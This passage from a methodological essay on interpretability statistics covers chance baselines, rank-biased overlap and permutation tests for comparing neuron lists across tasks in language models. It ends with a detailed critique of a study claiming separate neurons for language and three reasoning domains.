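Attention units overlap more at every cutoff, but they overlap about three times as much only in the top 1%. Uniform chance explains almost none of the change in this ratio, since subtracting the overlap expected by chance from both values at 10% still leaves a ratio of 1.9.

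A baseline can also change the meaning of a low score. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) selected the top 2% of neurons for each of several languages, found Jaccard indices of at most 0.0029, and described the sets as almost completely disjoint. If every neuron was eligible, random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.010, so the language sets overlap less than a third as much as chance predicts. A selection rule that favours neurons active in only one language could produce this result. The index for biomedical and elementary science questions, which the study attributes to shared biology, was between 0.0115 and 0.0162, only 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance value.

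In Li and Subramani's results for Gemma 2 2B, the neurons for addition shared an average of 8 with another task's set at K = 5%, 25 at K = 10% and 99 at K = 20%. Given the set sizes, the overlaps expected by chance are 2.9, 8.7 and 44. The overlap therefore grew twelvefold, while its ratio to chance stayed between 2.2 and 2.9. Removing a task's own neurons still did the most damage with larger sets, but the specificity gap for neurons under EAP-IG, averaged over tasks and models, fell from 29.4 percentage points at K = 10% to 18.1 at K = 30%.

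A method from research on gene activity can find where the sharing ends. In *New comparative genomics approach reveals a conserved health span signature across species*, Antosh, Fox and colleagues (2011) compared the 100 highest-ranked genes from two experiments, then lengthened both lists by 100 genes at a time until the total overlap was no longer significant or chance could explain the latest increase. The second condition matters in the example with 50 core units, where the total overlap stays significant up to a cutoff of about 2,000 even though every shared unit beyond the core is there by chance. Testing each increase would usually detect this soon after the first 100 units.

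Another method, *Rank–rank hypergeometric overlap*, tests the overlap between two gene rankings at many combinations of cutoffs. It can detect small but consistent changes that a fixed threshold might miss, and the two lists can have different lengths.

### The area between two curves

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) used an overlap curve to compare words instead of neurons. Their data included brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They asked which preceding words mattered when a language model predicted the next word, and which mattered when a linear model predicted the readers' brain activity from the language model's internal representations.

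In one study, researchers selected the smallest set of words for each task that supplied t% of the total attribution, using 15 values of t from 1 to 98. At each threshold, they also drew 100 pairs of random word sets with the same sizes as the real ones and averaged their Jaccard indices. The observed index was about 0.1 to 0.2 for thresholds up to 10%, where chance overlap was close to zero, and exceeded 0.8 at 98%. The baseline is needed to interpret the higher figure, because at 98% both sets contain most of the text and would overlap heavily by chance.

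Proietti and colleagues then calculated the area under each model's curve and compared it with the area for random sets using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. After correction for multiple tests, the observed area was significantly larger in every model. Testing the area avoids 15 separate tests on points that depend on each other, since every longer list contains the shorter ones.

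The exact p-values may be unreliable. Each brain scan covers about four words, while the model receives up to 640 words of text before each word, so neighbouring examples share over 99% of their words. If the test treated these examples as independent pairs, its p-values would be too small. The random sets also ignore word position, although recent words carry extra weight in both tasks. Drawing random words at the same distances from the end of the text would show how much overlap this shared weighting produces.

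Unequal set sizes also affect the area. Proietti and colleagues found that attribution was spread over more words for next-word prediction in early layers, and for brain prediction in middle and late layers. Size-matched random sets give the right chance value for unequal lists, but the difference in size still limits how high the Jaccard index can go. A model could therefore have a smaller area because its two tasks differ more in spread, even if the shorter list lies inside the longer one. This may partly explain the differences in area that the study found between models.

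The area between an observed curve and its baseline also depends on the range and scale of the horizontal axis. In the shared-core example, joining the four points in the table with straight lines gives an average gap of 0.049 when the axis is linear in k and 0.19 when it is logarithmic, because short lists take up more of the width on a logarithmic axis. Either scale is valid, but a researcher has to choose the range and scale before seeing the curve and report both. To get a p-value for the area, the researcher recalculates the whole curve after each shuffle and compares the observed area with the areas from the shuffles.

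### Does a peak reveal a compact core?

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for a calculation written in symbols, as Python code or as a word problem, and drew a conclusion from the shape of a curve. For each format, they used attribution patching to find 2,000 candidate neurons in each late layer, then re-ranked them by exact activation patching.

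The three-way Jaccard index peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and gradually declined beyond that. Naganna and colleagues argue that a large pool of generic neurons would have made the overlap rise steadily with longer lists. They conclude that the formats share a small core of neurons and that lower-ranked neurons are increasingly specific to one format.

Uniform chance can't explain the peak, because chance overlap always rises with k. It is also tiny here: three random lists of 100 from the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B have an expected index of about 0.00002. The shared set for addition in that model has 784 neurons. If the lists came from 16 layers with 200 neurons each, chance would produce fewer than one shared neuron on average.

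However, the peak does not show that the core is specific to arithmetic. In the example with 10,000 units, the curve would be the same if the 50 core units ranked at the top for every task the model can do.

The decline after the peak does not show that lower-ranked neurons are specific to a format either. Suppose all three formats use the same 1,000 neurons in a layer. Seventy-five have large effects and rank first in every format. The other 925 have small effects, and noise orders them differently in each format. The three-way index is then 1 at k = 75, about 0.51 at k = 100 and 0.19 at k = 200.

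Two more curves, which Naganna and colleagues don't report, would distinguish these explanations. The first is the overlap of each format with itself on fresh prompts. If it declines just as fast, noise is enough to explain the decline. The second is the overlap between arithmetic and a task that has a numerical answer but requires no calculation, such as recalling the year of an event. If that curve has the same peak, the core is not specific to calculation.

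Their interventions give better evidence that the shared neurons matter. They ablated all MLP neurons in the late layers except those shared by the three lists. With lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, performance on addition and subtraction was nearly normal. They also copied the shared neurons' activations from a correct run in one format to a failed run in another. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

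Random neurons are a weak control for specificity, though, because few of them would rank high on any task. Naganna and colleagues also labelled the patterns that the shared neurons respond to. For addition problems written in symbols, 79% of the labels in Llama 3 8B were about the result, such as its range or digits, rather than the numbers being added. Some of these neurons may therefore help the model write a particular number, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

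### Measures that use the whole ranking

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) replaces a single cutoff with a weighted average over all of them. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete or have only some items in common. If A_d is the shared fraction of the top d units, then

RBO = (1 − φ) · (A₁ + φA₂ + φ²A₃ + …).

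The persistence φ, usually written p in software, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly the weights decline. The average depth they cover is 1/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.9, that depth is ten units, which may suit a page of search results but is very short for a list of neurons.

RBO therefore still requires a choice of scale. The table applies it to the example with 50 core units in a pool of 10,000, assuming that the core units come in a different order for each task:

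| Persistence φ | Average depth | RBO | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

If the core units came in the same order for both tasks, RBO with φ = 0.9 would be nearly 1 instead of 0.20. A low RBO can therefore mean either that the tasks use different units or that they use the same units in a different order of importance. Unlike a single RBO value, the overlap curve shows which is the case.

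Ties can distort RBO as well as top-k sets. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that breaking ties by document number inflates the score. One of their corrected versions computes the average score over all possible orders of the tied items without listing each order. SAE features tied at an attribution score of zero need this correction unless the researcher ends the ranking before them.

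A simpler measure is average overlap, which *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) defines as the average of A_d over all depths. Over a complete ranking, random orders score about 0.50, and the shared core of 50 raises the score only to 0.52.

Rank correlation, such as Spearman's, needs no cutoff because it compares the positions of all units, but it hides the core even more. In the same example, Spearman's correlation is only 0.015, about 1.5 standard errors above zero. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) makes the same objection to Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, because agreement far down long rankings can outweigh the top positions.

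It is also easy to mistake a high rank correlation for strong overlap among the top units. Suppose half of the 10,000 units hardly respond to either task and always rank in the bottom half, and the order within each half is unrelated between tasks. Spearman's correlation is then 0.75, but the two tasks' top-100 lists share only two units on average. A high correlation may show only that both tasks leave the same units mostly inactive. It is useful for claims about the model as a whole, but not about its most important units.

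### Testing a cutoff chosen from the data

If a researcher calculates overlap at several cutoffs and reports only the strongest result, the p-value will be too small unless it is corrected for the other cutoffs tried. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of error circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose a selection criterion and to test the result.

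Lists at nearby cutoffs share many units, but overlap tests at different cutoffs can be only weakly correlated. If the lists hold shares p and q of the pool at two cutoffs, with p smaller than q, the correlation between their chance overlaps is p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)), which is only 0.09 for the top 1% and the top 10%. In a large pool, testing random lists at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and keeping the smallest p-value gives a value below 0.05 about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

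One solution is to choose the cutoff with half the prompts and calculate the overlap and its p-value with the other half. This also removes the bias from the reported effect size. New prompts are enough for a claim about the same two tasks. But if the researcher chose the cutoff because it best separates arithmetic tasks from language tasks, a claim about those kinds of task in general also needs new tasks.

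The alternative is to repeat the search within the permutation test:

```
calculate the overlap and its p-value at every cutoff
observed = the smallest of these p-values
repeat B times:
    shuffle the data and rebuild the rankings
    calculate the overlap and its p-value at every cutoff
    record the smallest p-value
b = number of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at or below the observed one
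```

The corrected p-value is again (1 + b)/(1 + B). The p-values inside the loop can come from the hypergeometric formula even if that null model is too simple, because they only put different cutoffs on a common scale, and the shuffle determines the null hypothesis. The test uses the same data to choose the cutoff and to test the overlap. This is legitimate because the same search for the best cutoff is run on every shuffle, which supports the argument in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that using data twice does not always invalidate a result.

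If rebuilding the rankings is slow, the researcher can reuse each shuffled ranking in several pairs. *Increasing Consistency of Disease Biomarker Prediction Across Datasets* shuffled the patient labels in each dataset 20 times and re-ranked the genes after each shuffle. Pairing every shuffled ranking from one dataset with every one from the other gave 400 null overlaps from only 40 rankings. The same approach works for two tasks if the researcher shuffles each task separately, and each pair can give a full curve of overlap across cutoffs. However, the 400 values are not independent because each ranking appears in 20 of them, so they estimate small p-values less precisely than 400 separate pairs of shuffles would.

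## Checking a published result step by step: 46 tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues concluded that language models use largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people, much as the human brain has separate networks for them. They published enough detail for a reader to work through most of the steps described so far.

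### The tasks and the main result

The study uses 46 tasks in four domains. Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two similar prompts that call for different answers.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" / "The actress" | stand / stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | "132 - 129 =" / "130 - 129 =" | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A flashlight pointed at charcoal / at a steel blade | absorbs / reflects |
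| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition / lost it | joyful / sad |

The formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic, code and simple algorithms. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the pairs the model answered correctly in both versions, and dropped a task if fewer than 60% of its pairs passed (random guessing would pass 25%). This left 35 to 46 tasks per model.

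They scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt and summed the scores over each task's pairs. From the neurons with positive scores, they selected the top 0.1%, which gave lists of 1,311 to 2,523 neurons. They calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of tasks and averaged it over the models that had both tasks.

The average index was 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. None of 10,000 random shuffles of the domain labels among the tasks produced a difference as large (p < 0.0001). Shuffling the labels among tasks, rather than among pairs of tasks, is the right choice here. The difference was also significant in each model, with within-domain overlap 3.5 to 5.9 times cross-domain overlap. Sorting the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone produced clusters that closely matched the four domains. The adjusted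 Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for a random one, was 0.78.

Formal reasoning supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs, so the within-domain average mostly reflects that domain. The average index is 14.2% between formal reasoning tasks, compared with 12.7% between physical tasks, 9.9% between language tasks and 8.6% between social tasks.

The shuffle also treats all 46 tasks as interchangeable, although many are variants of each other. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are combinations of three choices: two or three numbers, addition and subtraction or multiplication and division, and digits or words. By a rough count, the 46 tasks form 15 families, with six in language, four in formal, two in physical and three in social reasoning. A stricter test would average the overlaps between families and shuffle whole families among the domains. There are about 6.3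 million such shuffles, so the p-value could still be very small.

### Adding the chance baseline

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison at four cutoffs but gave no chance values. The table adds these values, calculated with the formula for two random lists of equal length.

| Neurons selected | Within domains | Across domains | Expected by chance | Across domains, as a multiple of chance | Ratio of within to across | Ratio after subtracting chance |
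|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 96 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 60 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

At the main cutoff, tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random lists would. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, where each list has about 2,294 neurons, two tasks from the same domain share about 480, two tasks from different domains share about 147, and two random lists would share about two. The domains are therefore distinct in that tasks overlap more within a domain than across domains, but the overlap across domains is still far above chance.

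Where the selected neurons are in the model explains little of this overlap. In all four domains, they are mainly in the same middle and late layers, which raises the expected overlap. But for both lists to share 147 neurons by chance, they would have to lie within little more than one of Llama's 80 layers.

Neurons that are selected for almost any task are a more likely explanation. If the same 147 neurons were on every list, they would account for all of the overlap between domains in this model. They can't explain the main contrast, because they would raise the overlap within domains too, so the tasks from other domains in effect serve as control tasks. But without a null model that matches firing rate or scale, we can't tell whether the 3.0% comes from these neurons or from mechanisms that particular pairs of tasks share. With up to 46 lists per model, a fixed-total shuffle could also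 show how much more each pair overlaps than we would expect from how often each neuron is selected across all tasks.

The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap falls from 5.4 to 1.4 as the lists grow. Han and colleagues suggest that the most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking, and add that some decline is inevitable because large sets from a finite pool must overlap. But the overlap expected from uniform random selection explains little of the decline, since subtracting it at the 5% cutoff only raises the ratio from 1.4 to about 1.5. The specialisation explanation may be right, but longer lists could also include more neurons whose activations vary widely on every task. Reversing the signs of the scores for random prompt pairs would show how much overlap those neurons produce at each cutoff.

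### How positive scores change the pool

The list lengths equal 0.1% of all MLP neurons, but the lists can include only neurons with positive scores. Suppose half of the neurons have positive scores on each task. If the signs on two tasks are unrelated, the chance values in the table still apply. If the same half is positive on both tasks, both lists draw from that half, and the expected index doubles to 0.1% at the main cutoff. Cross-domain overlap would then be 30 times chance instead of 60.

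This matters more for long lists. At 5%, the expected index would be 5.3% instead of 2.6%. If signs agreed completely within domains and were unrelated across them, the excess over chance would be 8.8 points within domains and 7.6 across, a ratio of only about 1.2. Complete agreement is unrealistic, and agreement in sign may reflect shared processing. Still, a report of results at 5% should include the number of neurons with positive scores on both tasks.

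### Templates that coincide with domains

Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. The prompt starts with a request for the physical outcome in several contexts, followed by two solved examples, a new context, and "Answer:". Han and colleagues added the examples because the models were too inaccurate without them.

Because of this template, 21 of the 36 pairs of physical tasks share a prompt format as well as a domain. If those 21 pairs had an average index of 20% and the other 15 only 2.5%, the domain's average would be 12.7%, the published value. But then physical tasks with different templates would overlap less than tasks from different domains do.

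The minimal pairs cancel out neurons that respond only to the template, but a neuron that helps turn a judgement into a one-word label after "Answer:" can still score high on all seven tasks. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token, where such neurons would be active. In these seven tasks, the two prompts in each pair also describe entirely different scenes, so they differ in much more than the physical property.

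The existing data would allow a partial test, because three social tasks also give two solved examples. The seven physical tasks form 14 pairs with the two other physical tasks, which share their domain but not their template. They form 21 pairs with the three social tasks, which have a similar template but a different domain. If domain matters more than template, the 14 same-domain pairs should overlap more. Han and colleagues link to their code and data, but their tables don't separate these pairs.

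Their averages do allow an estimate of the overlap between particular domains. A domain's average index with the other three is 1.0% for language, 3.1% for formal, 4.7% for physical and 3.0% for social tasks. If language overlaps equally with the others, these averages imply an index of about 6.0% between physical and social tasks, 5.6% between formal and physical tasks, and 2.5% between formal and social tasks. Without that assumption, the index between physical and social tasks is still at least about 3.5%. An index of 6.0% would be fairly close to the 8.6% among social tasks, which may be partly due to the similar templates. Templates can't explain the estimated 5.6% between formal and physical tasks, which don't share the template.

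Formal reasoning has a similar problem with its answers, because at least twelve of its 20 tasks have numbers as answers and none of the tasks in the other domains do. Naganna and colleagues found that many of the neurons shared by different forms of addition respond to the result. A task that requires recalling a year or a quantity without calculation would show how much of the overlap comes from producing numbers.

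A pilot experiment for *Decodable But Not Detachable* suggests that the prompt format matters. With full multiple-choice prompts, a model's activations at the last token clustered by the letter it was about to answer, not by the content of the question. The study therefore used only the questions to compare four groups of school and university subjects. It calculated the share of each neuron's activity that fell on each group. None of the 939,008 neurons in three models had more than 60% of its activity on one group. When the study compared English, Spanish, Chinese and code instead, 0.65% to 1.14% of the neurons passed this threshold.

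This does not contradict Han and colleagues, because the study ranked neurons by activation, used smaller models, and compared subjects that may require the same kind of reasoning. Switching off the neurons most selective for code also reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons. This supports their grouping of mathematics and code in the same domain.

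### The GPT-2 control

Han and colleagues anticipated the objection that their datasets or method might produce the four groups. They ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that can do most of the language tasks but few of the others. It answered both versions of a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning tasks. The last three rates are below the 25% expected from random choices because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions.

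In GPT-2, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 2.67 (p = 0.0003), but it fell to 1.57 (p = 0.05) without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the modular organisation depends on a model's ability to do the tasks. A fair comparison should also leave language out of the large models' ratio. The published averages for those models imply an index of about 13.2% within the three reasoning domains and 4.4% between them, a ratio of 3.0, so the large models still separate the reasoning domains more clearly than GPT-2 does.

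The effect is weaker in GPT-2 than in any large model, but by less than the order of magnitude Han and colleagues describe. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread, was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models. Without the social tasks, GPT-2's ratio rises to 4.36, about the same as the large models' ratio for all four domains, although its d is still only 0.44.

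The control rules out the possibility that the prompts alone produce the full pattern in any model. It doesn't rule out an effect of templates or answer formats in models that can use them. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of a prompt may not have neurons that turn a judgement into a label, so testing it can't show how much such neurons contribute in a larger model.

Noise could also account for part of the difference. GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% contains only about 37, and neuron scores may be unstable on tasks the model can't do. Repeating each GPT-2 selection on fresh examples and measuring its overlap with the original list would show whether the selections are stable enough to compare. A closer control would use the same model on tasks with the same template but unrelated content, such as choosing which of two labels comes first in the alphabet.

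### Four measures of prompt similarity

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, such as words for objects and materials in physical tasks and words for people and feelings in social tasks. Han and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways and tested whether it could explain the overlap. They first used each measure to sort the tasks into four clusters. They then fitted a regression that predicted the overlap of two tasks from their prompt similarity and whether they belong to the same domain.

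| Measure of similarity | What it compares | Match with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) | Domain coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Words, with more weight on distinctive ones | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| GloVe | Average meanings of words | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| SBERT | Meanings of whole prompts | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 32B input embeddings | The model's first representation of each token | 0.04 | 0.42 |

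Neuron overlap recovered the domains better (0.78) than any of the prompt similarity measures did, and the domain coefficient remained significant with each of them (p < 0.001). So none of these measures explains the whole pattern on its own.

The domain effect is smallest after adjusting for SBERT similarity, with a coefficient of 0.14. This means that, for equally similar prompts, overlap is 0.14 standard deviations higher between two tasks from the same domain than between two from different domains. Without any control, the Cohen's d values for the large models imply a difference of at least about 0.65 standard deviations. On this reading, the adjustment removes more than three quarters of the domain effect.

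The regression could correct too much. Two tasks about emotions have similar meanings partly because both require social reasoning, so the regression may remove some of the sharing that Han and colleagues want to measure. It could also correct too little, because none of the four measures directly records whether a prompt contains solved examples, ends in "Answer:" or calls for a number. The regression also assumes a linear relationship. If overlap rises steeply among near-identical prompts, most of which belong to the same domain, the domain coefficient will absorb part of that rise. Adding indicators for a shared template and a shared type of answer would address the main confound more directly than adding another measure of meaning.

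### Replacing one task's neurons during another task

To test whether the selected neurons affect other tasks, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the neurons selected for one task while the model did a second task. The new activations came from the alternative version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

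The first three columns below are averages over the six models. The last two come from a check in Qwen2.5 32B that set the activations to zero instead. All values are accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Domain | Own neurons replaced, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons replaced, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons replaced, tasks in this domain | Own neurons set to zero, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons set to zero, tasks in other domains |
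|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The average of 25.9 again owes much to the formal tasks. If each domain counts equally, the average loss within domains is 19.1 points.

This test is not fully independent of the overlap scores. Attribution scores estimate the effect of this same replacement, so the expected damage to the second task is roughly the sum of that task's scores over the replaced neurons. If the two lists have few neurons in common, that sum will usually be small. The test still confirms that the straight-line estimates are good enough to predict real effects, and it includes neurons that just missed the second task's list.

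Setting activations to zero, or to their average, is a more independent check. The losses are much smaller, but in every domain they are still larger for tasks in the same domain, so the pattern doesn't depend on one particular replacement. It also held at all four cutoffs in Qwen2.5 32B, although the ratio fell from 12.9 to 2.6 as the lists grew. Li and Subramani's neuron ablations, in other models and tasks, were similarly specific.

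Social reasoning has the weakest results. Its tasks lose 7.9 points when the neurons come from another social task and 3.7 points when they come from another domain, a ratio of only 2.1. Neither direction of the comparison is statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). Han and colleagues reply that the differences go in the expected direction and that ten of their twelve tests of individual domains are significant, including the one for overlap among social tasks (p = 0.017).

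The p-values are insignificant partly because the formal tasks affect each other strongly. About 12% of random groups of nine tasks contain at least six of the 20 formal ones, so a shuffled "social" group can show a larger difference than the real one even if the real social tasks have something in common. Shuffling only the social and physical labels would better test whether those two domains are separate.

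Some p-values for single domains in Qwen2.5 32B look too small. For social reasoning, the losses were 5.6 and 1.5 points with p = 0.0009, but the slightly larger difference in the six-model average had p = 0.074. For physical reasoning, the published p-value is below 0.0001. Shuffling tasks should have given a value closer to 0.003, because about 0.3% of random groups of nine tasks contain eight or more formal tasks, and most of these would probably show a larger difference than the real physical group. The test may have shuffled pairs of tasks instead, which would make the results for single domains in this model look more certain than they are.

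### The missing ceiling

Han and colleagues don't report how much a task's list overlaps with a second list made for the same task from fresh examples, so it is hard to tell whether the within-domain overlap of 12.9%, which is a shared fraction of about 23%, is high or low. If two lists for the same task shared 80% of their neurons, within-domain overlap would lie only 23% of the way from the cross-domain floor of about 6% to that ceiling, and tasks in the same domain would use mostly different neurons. If the two lists shared 30%, it would lie 71% of the way, and tasks in the same domain would use many of the same neurons, with noise hiding most of the sharing.

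The lists can't be mostly noise, because the six models largely agree on which pairs of tasks overlap most. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two models' overlaps averages 0.70. However, this agreement doesn't show whether templates contribute to the overlaps, since every model received the same prompts.

Noise may also differ between domains. Two social tasks have only 204 and 288 prompt pairs, while most tasks have 1,000 or more. With fewer pairs, the neuron lists may be less stable, which would lower the measured overlap among social tasks even if those tasks shared as many neurons as the formal ones.

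Kryvosheieva and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 46-task study, showed that this check is feasible by running it on seven smaller models with 500 sentence pairs in each half. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. But the drop from removing the selected units ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another, so even a stable list doesn't guarantee a large effect on behaviour.

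### Which conclusions stand

In all six models, tasks within these four groups share more of their highest-scoring neurons than tasks from different groups do. Chance, common neurons and the choice of layers can't explain this difference. It is still uncertain how much of it comes from the kind of reasoning and how much from templates, answer types and near-duplicate tasks.

The separation between language and the other domains has the best support. Language tasks have an average index of 1.0% with other tasks, and replacing their neurons lowers performance on those tasks by less than half a percentage point. However, the prompts differ in form as well as content, since most language tasks involve continuing an ordinary sentence, while many of the others involve answering a question.

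It is less clear that the eight language tasks share a general language mechanism, because five of them test agreement between words. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, agreement tasks of the same type shared 23% to 69% of their units, but tasks about quantifiers shared only 2%, slightly less than they shared with other kinds of grammar. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared the connections that five models use for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, and five about its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The connections overlapped little between the two groups, but also little among the tasks about form. However, the connections selected for one task about form could perform the other tasks about form better than they could perform the tasks about use.

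The separation between physical and social reasoning is the least certain. These two domains have the most similar templates, probably overlap more than any other two, and have the weakest results when one task's neurons are replaced during another. A decisive test would be to write tasks from both domains in the same two or more templates, then compare task pairs that share only a domain with task pairs that share only a template.

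The phrase "largely separate neurons" also needs a comparison with tasks in the same domain. On average, about 94% of the neurons on a task's list are missing from the list of a task in another domain, compared with about 77% for a task in the same domain. These results support a difference of degree better than a division of the model into four modules.

The parallel with the human brain depends on how Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains. They acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested directly against brain activity, and they describe the assignments as well-motivated hypotheses. The overlap scores can show that the models' neurons fit this grouping, but confirming that the brain groups the tasks the same way would require brain recordings from people doing them.
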